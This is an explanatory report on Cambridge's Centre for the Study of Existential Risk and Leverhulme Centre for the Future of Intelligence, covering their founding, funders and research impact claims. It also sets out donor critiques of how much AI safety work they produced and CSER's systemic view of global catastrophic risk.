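# Outcomes of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

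## The two centres, their founders and their funders

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) are research centres at the University of Cambridge. CSER dates from 2012 and studies threats that could kill everyone or permanently destroy civilisation, including engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). LCFI opened in 2016 on a ten-year grant of £10 million. It studies only AI, but covers most of AI's possible effects on people, from the long-term dangers of very capable machines to present-day injustice. Both centres were early attempts to help with the risks of AI through academic research. Donors and researchers have since disagreed about how well they succeeded, and much of the disagreement stems from how the centres began and who funded them.

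### The founding of CSER

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair when CSER began, shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Price asked what Tallinn did these days, and Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk from AI, according to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as of heart disease or cancer, according to Price's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). In the account Price gave when the University of Cambridge announced the centre, Tallinn thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than heart disease or cancer, but only in his pessimistic moments. In both versions, Price was impressed that the worry came from someone who had spent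 his career in the computer industry.

Price took the idea to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risk, in 2003. Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre. Its website went live in June 2012, and the University publicised the plan that November.

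At that point CSER was a proposal with a list of eminent advisers but no premises or long-term funding. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* records that Tallinn's donation paid to set it up, but a research team needed much more money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined in November 2012 to build the organisation and became its executive director, told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university will fund a centre once it has famous names attached. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre still did not exist as a physical place. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors to hire three postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term contracts. The first of them started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

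For almost three years, CSER was mainly a network based in Cambridge, with no research team. It held meetings, including one on existential risk with the German government in September 2014 and a debate in March 2015 on experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. The first results of Tallinn's initial gift were therefore events, introductions and fundraising.

The founders also wanted different things. At an anniversary panel that CSER (2021) wrote up, Tallinn recalled three visions for the centre: strong links to the British government, more impact for the topic in the world at large, and "hardcore" academic research. He said the field had been short of money, talented people and reputation in 2011. Price had emphasised reputation most when the University announced the centre. He argued that ideas may go unstudied just because they sound like science fiction, and that this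 neglect adds to the danger if the risks are real. He told Hebden that the founders chose very well-respected advisers, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of flakiness.

CSER also moved quickly into synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, which Hebden credits to Rees's influence. AI was therefore clearly one risk among several from the centre's first year, although it was the main worry of a donor who had helped to start the centre.

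### The Leverhulme grant

LCFI grew out of CSER. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, held a competition for its first Research Centres. The Trust wanted thinking "capable of creating a step-change in our understanding", and offered each winner up to £10 million over ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed a bid on the future of AI at CSER, together with Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. The bid won one of four awards, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, and the partners announced the result in December 2015.

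Price became director of the new centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, as his deputy. The centre had three partner groups, which it called spokes. Their leaders were the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the AI researchers Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across these universities and others, and thought the research posts would most likely begin in April 2017. He valued the length of the grant as much as its size, because ten years of funding would let good people expect a lasting career in the subject.

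Cambridge shared the £10 million grant with LCFI's spokes at other universities, including Oxford. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then the largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), he welcomed the grant as a way to scale up his institute's research. Dividing LCFI's results by £10 million is misleading if those results exclude what the spokes did with their share.

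The Leverhulme Trust's purpose was academic. In the newsletter listing the winners, it said that LCFI would develop a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of AI. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, from Cambridge's data science centre, summarises the rules for a later round of the same scheme. The Trust favours higher-risk, curiosity-driven research that may establish or reshape a field, and it expects the social sciences and humanities to play a full part. The rules do not require a centre to reduce a risk, but they exclude any centre that duplicates existing work on a similar scale.

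LCFI was to be independent of CSER, though the two planned to work together closely. Both covered the dangers of advanced AI, and CSER also covered all other existential risks, including those from volcanic eruptions. LCFI covered only AI, but over both the near and the long term, so it could study problems outside CSER's remit, such as unfair hiring software. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that LCFI would focus on the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI, but have a broader remit than CSER's own AI work, which concentrated on catastrophe and on superintelligence (machines far more capable than people). He gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of the nearer-term problems LCFI would take on.

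### What counts as AI safety

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Ó hÉigeartaigh described it in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* as a threat that might wipe out humanity. The bird flu experiments debated at CSER are an example of the kind of case the centre had in mind. In that debate, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that an accidental release was unlikely but could start a pandemic that killed more than a billion people, so a year of work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who co-authored one of the experiments, replied that the knowledge they produced was vital for deciding how to prepare for a natural pandemic.

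AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through either technical methods or rules and institutions. One example is the centres' joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, whose researchers study how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways and what could steer those effects.

Alignment, the technical part of AI safety, is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Russell is the clearest example of an alignment researcher among LCFI's original partners, since he works on machines that learn what people want and defer to them. AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use AI, and research on them. The AI policy postdoc that CSER planned to hire in 2016 was a governance post.

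Much less of the work at Cambridge counts as "AI safety" if the term means only alignment than if it also includes governance.

### Two funders with different aims

Tallinn made his money in technology and has put much of it into AI, as gifts and investments. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from technology, and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). He was also an investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. Doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, reports that he later led the first large funding round for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He publicly pledged a level of giving for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, and has published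 an overview of his gifts for each of those years.

The Leverhulme Trust has no such cause. It turned 100 in 2025 and puts about £120 million a year into British research, according to Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025). In 2024 its nineteen staff handled nearly 4,000 applications and made 661 grants (Leverhulme Trust, 2024). LCFI's £1 million a year is less than one per cent of the Trust's spending that year. The Trust also funded a centre for forensic science in the same first round. Gordon Marshall, then the Trust's director, called the new centres an investment in "discovery-led research" and a vote of confidence in British researchers.

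Critics of the two centres often compare them with alignment-focused bets, meaning gifts to or investments in organisations whose main purpose is to make advanced AI safe by technical means. The comparison is fair for Tallinn, who cared chiefly about AI risk, knew the alternatives, and could have given the money he gave CSER to an alignment group or put it into a company. It fits the Leverhulme grant badly, because if the Cambridge bid had lost, the Trust would most likely have funded another academic centre, quite possibly on a subject unrelated to AI. The grant did take up the time of people whom alignment groups might have wanted to employ, but that loss is smaller than £10 million and harder to measure.

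This reasoning relies on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or the centre. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a summary of a $1 million grant, claims that CSER could not have recruited the historian Matthew Connelly, who became director in July 2023, without the institute's support. If so, the grant's counterfactual impact was Connelly's whole directorship, but it was much smaller if another donor would have stepped in or a cheaper candidate would have done nearly as well. The claim comes from the funder and the recipient, which have the most reason to make it, and outsiders cannot test it by rerunning the search.

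A separate problem is deciding how much of an outcome to credit to each contributor. CSER lists among its achievements a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI. CSER says only that it helped to organise the meeting, and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself called it the Future of Life Institute's conference. Both organisations can truthfully list the conference, so anyone who adds up their lists will count it twice. Credit for broader outcomes is even harder to divide. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER's work with having led governments and AI businesses worldwide to introduce measures against existential risk, but many other groups were pressing the same governments and businesses at the time.

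### The centres in 2026

CSER and LCFI now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge opened in November 2023. The Institute also includes the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which builds AI systems as well as studying them. The Institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, was its first director and now shares the post with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing who heads the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

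The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 people across all three centres in 2026, including administrators. The number at CSER alone is uncertain. CSER's website gives a full-time team of fourteen, but the passage appears to be some years old. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* directory lists 18 members, but it includes five affiliates or visitors and omits the current director. A reasonable guess is that CSER has a core staff in the teens.

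That director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025 and who studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Connelly had left for a post at Columbia University well before the end of the five years that the Future of Life Institute's money was meant to cover. CSER's advertisement for a successor, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered an initial one-year term and made a permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's course in global risk and resilience. Feder reported in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that the course's first class of about 30, from 14 countries, graduated in July 2026, and that CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027.

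CSER's scope remains as broad as Rees made it. Amadae defends this breadth by arguing that different disasters do similar damage. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can each cut off food supplies, so one measure may protect against all of them. CSER advertised for an assistant professor to start in 2026, and the likely fields listed in the University of Cambridge's advertisement, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, included transformative technologies, the breakdown of global systems, disaster management and international security. The advertisement did not mention AI, which would fall under transformative technologies.

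At LCFI, Cave is academic director and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director. The centre teaches master's courses on the ethics of AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, its research covers algorithmic transparency, automated warfare, machine consciousness, feminist approaches to AI and the effects of AI on democracy. AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs, still links LCFI with CSER. Imperial and Berkeley are still listed as spokes in 2026, but Oxford is not. The Leverhulme grant was for ten years from the centre's launch in 2016, and LCFI is now looking for donors and companies to support its work.

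## The case that the centres were worth the money

CSER's founders wanted, in words still on its website, "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the university's reputation, towards securing humanity's long-term future. The case for the centres starts from the theory that a small group at a famous university can found a field of research, bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and get governments to listen. AI: Futures and Responsibility, the centres' joint programme, also plans to put its research into practice by working with governments and companies.

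In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge* (2021), Rees described a new category of global risks that could set civilisation back catastrophically, and called the stakes very high. If he is right, a centre that costs a few million pounds need only reduce the risk very slightly to be worth the money. But it does have to reduce the risk, so this argument depends heavily on evidence that the centres influenced somebody.

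In its *Unit-level environment template*, a statement written for a national assessment of research, the University of Cambridge called CSER "an outstanding success" and arguably the world's leading centre for the study of extreme technological risk. It counted LCFI among CSER's achievements and said the two centres had attracted more than £20 million. It also said both had become international "brands" that drew offers of collaboration.

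### How Cambridge put its case to the REF

The main document on this side is a four-page case study on CSER, *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*. The University of Cambridge submitted it to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the United Kingdom's periodic grading of university research. Expert panels grade each subject at each university on its publications, research environment and impact outside academia. Impact counted for a quarter of the overall grade in 2021.

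Universities had a financial reason to do well in REF 2021. According to its guidance for testimonial writers, the results inform the block grants that public funding bodies have paid universities since 2022–23. Cambridge entered its philosophers together with its historians and philosophers of science, the equivalent of 72.6 full-time posts, and a unit of that size had to submit six case studies. Each counted for about four per cent of the unit's overall grade. One of the six was about CSER and another was about LCFI.

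Universities write the case studies themselves. Under REF 2021's rules, they had to choose their strongest examples, which did not need to be representative. A case study has at most five pages, with up to six references to research, a narrative of about 750 words on its impact, and a list of outside sources that could corroborate the claims. The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", which the rules define as meaning that the impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without it. The university argues that its research meets this test, and the panel decides whether to accept the argument.

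Under REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019), panels judge the reach of an impact (how many of the people it could have affected were actually affected) and its significance (how much it changed things for them). They work mainly from the case study. REF staff hold the corroborating evidence for audits and do not routinely pass it to the panels.

In REF 2021, Cambridge's philosophy unit received four stars, the top grade, for 66.7 per cent of its impact, three stars for 16.6 per cent and two stars for 16.7 per cent (*Results and submissions*). The four-star share was well above the arts and humanities average of 46.4 per cent (*Overview report by Main Panel D and Sub-panels 25 to 34*, 2022).

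The REF publishes grades for a whole unit, not for individual cases, so the CSER case study may have earned four stars, three or two. The University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021* reports that four of the unit's six cases got four stars, so without other information, CSER's chance of having done so would be two in three. The announcement mentions computer games, the regulation of AI, the law of civil partnerships and wellbeing in public policy as examples of the cases' subjects, but not existential risk. This omission could be a hint that CSER's case did not get four stars, but the evidence is weak because Cambridge did not link the examples to the grades.

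The centres also can't take all the credit for the unit's improvement. REF's *View submission* shows that in 2014 all of the Cambridge philosophers' impact was rated three stars rather than four, but they entered that round without the historians and philosophers of science.

### What Cambridge claimed for CSER

The table sets out the main claims in the CSER case study and the evidence that Cambridge listed for each.

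| Claim | Evidence listed |
|---|---|
| Two international conferences, over 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors | None |
| Influence on the Future of Life Institute | Testimonial from its president, one of its co-founders |
| Contribution to a biosecurity project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation | Testimonial from its vice-chair |
| Two reports on global catastrophic risk for the Global Challenges Foundation | The two reports |
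| A Vatican workshop that fed into a papal letter on climate change | The letter |
| A parliamentary group and a draft bill on future generations | Testimonials from the group's coordinator and its co-chair |
| Policy advice to the European Commission, the United Nations and others | A copy of CSER's advice, web pages about events, a UN report and a testimonial from a Finnish professor |
| More caution among AI companies about publishing research | Testimonial from a manager at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI developers and others |

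The workshop figures work out to five or six a year. Cambridge wrote that the workshops brought academics together with people from governments, international bodies, charities, think tanks and technology. CSER names three workshop topics on its website, all of them biological: the treaty against biological weapons, gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population) and advances in biological engineering.

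These numbers prove little under REF 2021, which treated attendance at an event as a possible sign of reach but not, on its own, as evidence of significance. Cambridge traced only a few meetings to a result, such as the workshop with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that led to the Malicious Use report. Other workshops may have mattered too, since two people who meet in Cambridge may start working together years later without anyone recording how they met. But without such records, outsiders cannot tell which workshops changed something.

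The claims about advising other organisations vary in strength. The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned two reports from CSER in 2019, so it clearly valued the centre's expertise, and Cambridge claims that the reports contributed to the foundation's recommendations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's vice-chair, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, praised a partnership between his organisation and a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College, to which CSER researchers had contributed, but CSER's share of the credit is unclear. Cambridge's case study is vaguest about the Future of Life Institute. It lists the institute as an organisation that CSER influenced and describes its work, but does not identify anything the institute did differently as a result.

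The REF's rules also excluded part of what CSER's supporters value most. Effects on academic research do not count as impact, so Cambridge could not claim credit for academics elsewhere who took up the subject. The case study therefore focuses on "non-academic research centres" and is weak evidence for or against the claim that CSER founded an academic field.

### The Vatican workshop

The most striking example in the case study began in May 2014, when Partha Dasgupta, an economist and chair of CSER's management board, co-organised a workshop with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences at the Vatican. Afterwards he asked the Pope in person to speak publicly about climate change and call on people to take better care of the Earth. In April 2015 the Vatican published a report based on the workshop, with Dasgupta as one of its four corresponding authors. According to the University of Cambridge,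 that report "partly informed" *Laudato si'*, the Pope's May 2015 letter on the environment.

The sequence is plausible and the wording is modest, but CSER's own part is less clear. The letter came four months before the centre's first postdoctoral researcher started work. Dasgupta had been a Cambridge professor since 1992, and might well have organised the same workshop if CSER had never existed. Cambridge also wrote that research by CSER's philosophers had made possible every impact in the case study, which is hard to reconcile with an example about an economist. The only evidence listed for the link is the letter, which shows what the Pope thought about the climate but not whether Dasgupta had persuaded him.

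The episode supports the idea that eminent people can reach influential people, since the chair of CSER's board was able to present his argument to a pope. It is weak evidence that Tallinn's gift changed what the Pope wrote, and it has nothing to do with AI.

### How far to trust the evidence

Six of the twelve items of evidence for the CSER case study are testimonials. REF 2021 advised people writing testimonials to talk to the researchers first about what they had contributed, to keep to facts, and to explain whether the research was the main evidence behind a change or one piece among many. The published case study quotes only short extracts, so readers cannot tell whether the writers explained how much the research contributed.

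Cambridge also chose the people it asked, some of whom had ties to CSER. Tallinn, for instance, co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Some of the other evidence is no more independent. The copy of CSER's advice to the European Commission proves that CSER sent it, but not that officials used it.

The university and its researchers had an interest in the result. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Pathways to linking science and policy in the field of global risk*, a guide for researchers, points out that the REF counts effects on public policy. Cambridge therefore probably settled doubtful questions of credit in its own favour, though this does not make the claims false.

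The omissions matter more for judging whether the centres were worth the money. The form has no section for failures, so it doesn't show how many projects failed. Cambridge also did not compare CSER's results with their cost. A centre with a few successes and many expensive failures could produce the same four pages as one that succeeded at nearly everything.

Cambridge appears to have been wrong when it wrote in the case study that all six of the research outputs it cited had been peer reviewed. The reference list describes one of them, the Malicious Use report, as an arXiv report, and arXiv is a website where researchers post papers without peer review. The mistake probably did not affect the grade, because REF 2021 treated peer review as only one possible sign of quality and applied its minimum standard to the research as a whole, not to every item. Still, it is a reason to check the case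 study's other sweeping statements individually.

The best reply to these doubts is that testimonials from decision-makers are often the only direct evidence of influence, because officials seldom write down which conversation changed their minds. A citation can show that somebody read a report, and a date can show that advice came before a decision, but only the person who decided can explain what persuaded them. Without such testimony, almost any successful quiet persuasion would look like a failure.

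The University of Cambridge's LCFI case study, *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, gives evidence that the centre influenced the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the institute to study the social effects of data and AI, with £5 million for research over five years. Tim Gardam, the foundation's chief executive, wrote that contributions by LCFI's director at a Royal Society seminar initially shaped the foundation's approach to the institute's remit. The foundation then paid LCFI for a study to guide the institute's first months, and Gardam wrote that the institute's mission statement and strategy reflect the study's conclusions. His testimonial is much stronger evidence than a general statement that a centre was influential, because he led the foundation and named the seminar and the study, and because anyone can compare the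 study with the published strategy.

That case study is also the more careful of the two. In it, Cambridge admitted that LCFI was "one of many organisations lobbying" for a new government body on AI, and specified which of the centre's research outputs had been peer reviewed. Its examples of convening also make the purpose clearer than a count of workshops would. LCFI researchers led one of the four tracks at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in 2018, and in 2019 the centre launched a joint research centre on AI ethics with a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

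Gardam could report that LCFI shaped his foundation's plans, but even an honest and well-placed witness could not know whether another group of academics, given the same seminar and commission, would have recommended much the same thing.

### The case in 2025 and 2026

CSER's case for itself now also rests on its new master's course and on Amadae's defence of its breadth. These are arguments for the centre's future more than claims about what its early funders got for their money. As evidence of its past influence, CSER's website still relies on older achievements, including the Vatican workshops and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference.

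REF 2029 (2025) has kept the structure of the case studies for the next formal assessment, and panels will again judge them by significance and reach. If Cambridge submits another case study on either centre, it will again choose the examples itself.

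## The case that they produced little AI safety for the money

The University of Cambridge could list a papal letter on climate change among CSER's successes because the REF rewards influence on any subject. Critics of the centres take the view of a donor who gave money to make advanced AI safer, and who would therefore see no value in that letter. They believe that advanced AI is the largest existential risk, and that the main way to reduce it is research good enough to persuade the researchers who build AI. They also expect a centre with a broad mandate to spend most of its money on other things.

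Larks, a pseudonymous donor with experience in finance, has made this case most fully. From 2016 to 2021 Larks published a yearly review of AI safety organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with their money and work. The reviews were written for readers who had already decided to focus on AI, and Larks warned that anyone who cared about other risks should rate CSER more highly than Larks did.

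### How Larks judged the organisations

Each year Larks read the papers an organisation had published over roughly twelve months, judged how useful they were, and compared their total value with the organisation's budget. The comparison depended on Larks's judgement because research has no common measure of value like profit for companies or years of life saved for health charities. Larks asked what each paper added and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Mathematical work did well on both questions. New theorems build on old ones, whereas a new overview of the field often just replaces the last one.

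Larks largely left out conferences, outreach and policy work, for two reasons. Many groups were raising concern about AI at once, and Larks could not tell which of them deserved the credit. Larks also expected no useful policy until leading AI researchers agreed that there was a problem, because governments take advice from experts on technical subjects, and thought that pressing for regulation too early might turn those researchers against safety, much as campaigns against genetically modified food had antagonised scientists.

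The first reason justifies uncertainty about the value of policy work. But a comparison that omits the work treats it as worth zero while still counting the money spent on it as a cost. This matters a lot for CSER, which exists partly to advise governments and bring people together. Its *Six Month Report* (2019) reports, for example, that Ó hÉigeartaigh attended a meeting of the Partnership on AI and helped its working group on safety-critical AI draw up several project proposals. The Partnership's members include the companies that build AI, so this was an attempt to persuade the people Larks wanted to persuade, but a review of papers would have missed it.

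LCFI does worse than CSER under these rules. In 2018 Larks saw little reason to fund work on biased algorithms, unemployment or driverless cars unless it also helped with much more capable systems. Larks expected car companies to solve their own safety problems because they have strong incentives to. Larks also argued that AI able to do almost every job would put human survival in question, and that anyone who had solved that problem would probably have solved mass unemployment too. Larks dismissed most writing on bias as complaints that AI systems learn from data instead of from the writer's moral views. That is a contestable political judgement, and a donor could share all of Larks's worries about advanced AI without accepting it.

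### The reviews from 2016 to 2021

In December 2016, four years after the University publicised the plan for CSER, Larks found no published research on the centre's website. CSER said it could not yet share several pieces that were in peer review. Larks called the lack of public research over several years "somewhat disappointing" and urged the centre to post work before journals accepted it, so that donors could judge it. Larks gave CSER much of the credit for the Leverhulme grant, but wondered how a second centre in the same city would find staff when the first had struggled to.

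Ó hÉigeartaigh replied a year later, in the comments on the 2017 review. He wrote that CSER's first researcher had arrived in autumn 2015, so the centre had been doing research for about one year, not several, when Larks criticised it. Until then Ó hÉigeartaigh had been its only employee, working part-time on grant applications, planning and lectures. The staffing figures in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) support him. The centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, and by his account most of the postdocs started in the middle of 2016. Few academics new to a subject could publish a peer-reviewed paper on it within six months.

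He was right that Larks had judged the researchers too early. But the delay was a disadvantage for an early donor, because an existing alignment group could have spent the money on research immediately.

CSER had a page of publications by the end of 2017, and the ones Larks discussed were mostly about the foundations of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought the topic was valuable for AI safety in general but could not see how one of the papers was directly relevant to it. Larks also guessed that a little under half of CSER's budget went on AI risk. If so, more than half of an unrestricted gift from a donor who wanted to fund AI safety would have paid for work on other subjects.

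In 2018 Larks acknowledged that CSER had published more than before, and that some of it might be earlier work that had taken time to appear. Larks now criticized the researchers' choice of topics, calling it "somewhat eclectic" and worrying that it would make them less effective. The review covered papers on whether scientific institutions discourage risk-taking, on awarding research grants by lottery, and on the difficulty of experimenting with geoengineering. Larks thought that reforming all of science funding would be a very indirect way to prevent a catastrophe.

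Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked Larks for the review and added fourteen publications that it had missed. These largely supported the complaint, since he labelled only two as being about AI, and the others included papers on waterbird conservation, invasive species and high-yield farming. He listed CSER researchers as co-authors on nine of the fourteen, so some may have cost the centre very little. He also mentioned policy briefs outside the review's scope that CSER had written for the House of Lords at its request, including one on AI safety and existential risk.

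The most damaging comparison was with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group with no single base that also studies many risks and mostly writes about strategy. In 2018 Larks suspected that it had produced as much as CSER on a far smaller budget. Larks's preference for mathematics and lack of interest in other risks do not easily explain the gap, because they would have counted against both groups. Friendship does not easily explain it either, since in 2017 Larks disclosed having friends at CSER and none at the institute. Someone from CSER had also encouraged donors to support the institute, in the comments on the 2016 review, because it did useful work with very little money.

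Still, the comparison was of written output, and the two groups had different jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that setting up LCFI took up much of CSER leaders' time in 2016 and 2017. The institute had no such project, and another of its donors had advised it to put quality ahead of quantity.

Larks did not choose CSER for a donation in 2016, 2017 or 2018. Larks gave first to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the mathematics of alignment, and to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Larks had once interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is a reason to suspect some bias. But Larks stopped giving to it in 2018 because it had decided to keep most of its new research secret, so Larks demanded published work from a favoured group as well as from CSER.

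By 2021 Larks was more positive about some of CSER's work. Larks called one paper, on whether competition law would allow AI companies to cooperate on safety, "excellent", and praised a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, led from Oxford with co-authors from CSER, as more realistic than many earlier policy pieces. Both were policy work, which Larks had mostly set aside in the early reviews. But Larks agreed with another reviewer that many of CSER's researchers were not really doing longtermist work, which is work aimed mainly at improving humanity's distant future.

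### Sempere's count of researchers

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), the other reviewer, Nuño Sempere, sorted the researchers on CSER's website by how well their work fitted his priorities. He counted about 5 as "aligned", 4 as uncertain and 14 as "unaligned or unproductive", leaving out six support staff. "Aligned" here means sharing longtermist priorities, not working on technical alignment.

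On these figures, Sempere valued the work of about a fifth of the researchers. If all four uncertain cases were aligned, the share would rise to 9 out of 23, still below half. A majority would be aligned only if he had also misjudged at least three of the other fourteen.

Misjudgements on that scale are quite possible. Sempere looked into CSER after a colleague told him something about it was "weird", and he classified the researchers by skimming their past work. He warned readers against using any of the post's evaluations for real decisions, and said he had found significant errors in two similar posts of his own. Commenters told him the assessment of CSER was "almost unfairly subjective", and he added their remark to the text.

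Sempere had labelled the section on CSER an "unmitigated inside view". He explained in the comments that CSER's leaders presumably thought their centre valuable and probably knew more about it than he did, so he should have averaged his impression with theirs, but had not. A reader pointed out that this was true of every organisation in the post, and Sempere replied that it had stood out for CSER because his verdict was so negative.

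The count is also a poor measure of AI safety work. Sempere was asking who worked on the long-term future, so his five could include people who study pandemics or nuclear war. His third group combines researchers who worked hard on subjects he did not care about with researchers who, in his view, produced little, and only the latter would be a sign of a badly run centre.

Sempere's count of researchers left out other things he valued. In the same post he was fairly positive about the parliamentary group for future generations, which had one full-time employee in 2020, and considered it promising and very cheap. Cambridge had claimed the group as part of CSER's impact. Sempere treated the connection as a drawback and wrote that he would be more excited if the group's advisers came mostly from Oxford. But if CSER deserves even a modest share of the credit for the group, his assessment of the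 centre was too low by his own standards.

Some of the distrust may also come from treating CSER as a single school of thought. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that much of the centre is indifferent to or disagrees with the unorthodox views that effective altruists associate with it. That is a reason to judge its researchers individually, as Sempere tried to do, but with a closer reading than his.

### Judging by a donor's own priorities

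Sempere and Larks both judged CSER by what they personally wanted from it, which was reasonable for deciding where to send their own money. A donor who thinks AI is the greatest danger has no reason to pay for research on waterbirds, however good it is, and Sempere invited readers to repeat the exercise using their own values. But they measured only how well the centre suited one kind of donor. A reader who worries about several risks could accept all of Larks's observations and still think CSER a good use of money.

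Even for an AI donor, the criticism is stronger against CSER than against LCFI, because some of the Leverhulme money went to groups that Larks admired. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of Larks's two main choices in 2016, was an LCFI spoke. In 2018 Larks chose to donate to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's alignment group at Berkeley. Larks had earlier listed the Leverhulme Trust among the funders that helped start the group. Russell also led LCFI's Berkeley spoke, so the Trust's contribution probably came out of LCFI's £10 million grant. An AI donor should therefore credit the grant with some of the alignment research at Berkeley.

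These amateur reviews matter a lot in the debate because professional funders explain so little in public. Larks found that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had published only a minimal explanation of a $13.4 million grant to the Oxford institute in 2018. A forum user complained in Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023) that EA Funds, whose Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for AI safety, in effect asked donors to trust it. Larks replied that the yearly reviews had come to take a huge amount of "somewhat painful" work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

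Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has often criticised Anthropic and other AI companies in public, wrote that he had seen no sign that this affected the willingness of the core AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), to fund him. This suggests that specialist funders take at least one of the Cambridge researchers seriously. But it is weak evidence of their opinion of the centres, since a funder can support one person's project and still agree with Larks about the institution.

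## The case against judging them by AI safety

Two independent arguments count against judging the Cambridge centres by a particular donor's priorities, as Larks and Sempere did. Researchers at CSER argue that catastrophes interact, so a group that studies climate, disease, food and conflict together can learn things that a group studying only AI would miss. The argument for LCFI is that AI already affects justice, work and culture, and that these effects deserve study even if they never contribute to a catastrophe.

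### Risks that feed one another

CSER's *Global systemic risk*, a web page on the centre's own research, objects to the usual practice of studying AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately. It argues that small local shocks can spread across a connected world, and that slow pressures can leave societies less able to survive the next shock.

Conventional lists of existential risks include only the very largest volcanic eruptions. CSER's researchers looked at places where critical infrastructure sits close to volcanoes, and identified "pinch points" where a smaller eruption could do damage far beyond its own region. They have also mapped how climate change could contribute to a global catastrophe, and studied how societies collapse and whether they could recover.

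Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, set out the theory behind this work. Constantin Arnscheidt, a researcher at CSER, and his co-authors divide the problem into four parts:

- A hazard is the event or process that could start a disaster, such as a war or a new disease.
- Vulnerability determines how much harm a hazard does. The world's food supply is vulnerable because it relies on a few staple grains, and a few countries and companies dominate production.
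- Amplification is the process that makes the damage larger than the first impact. In March 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.
- Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a war that stopped the spraying would let the planet warm very quickly.

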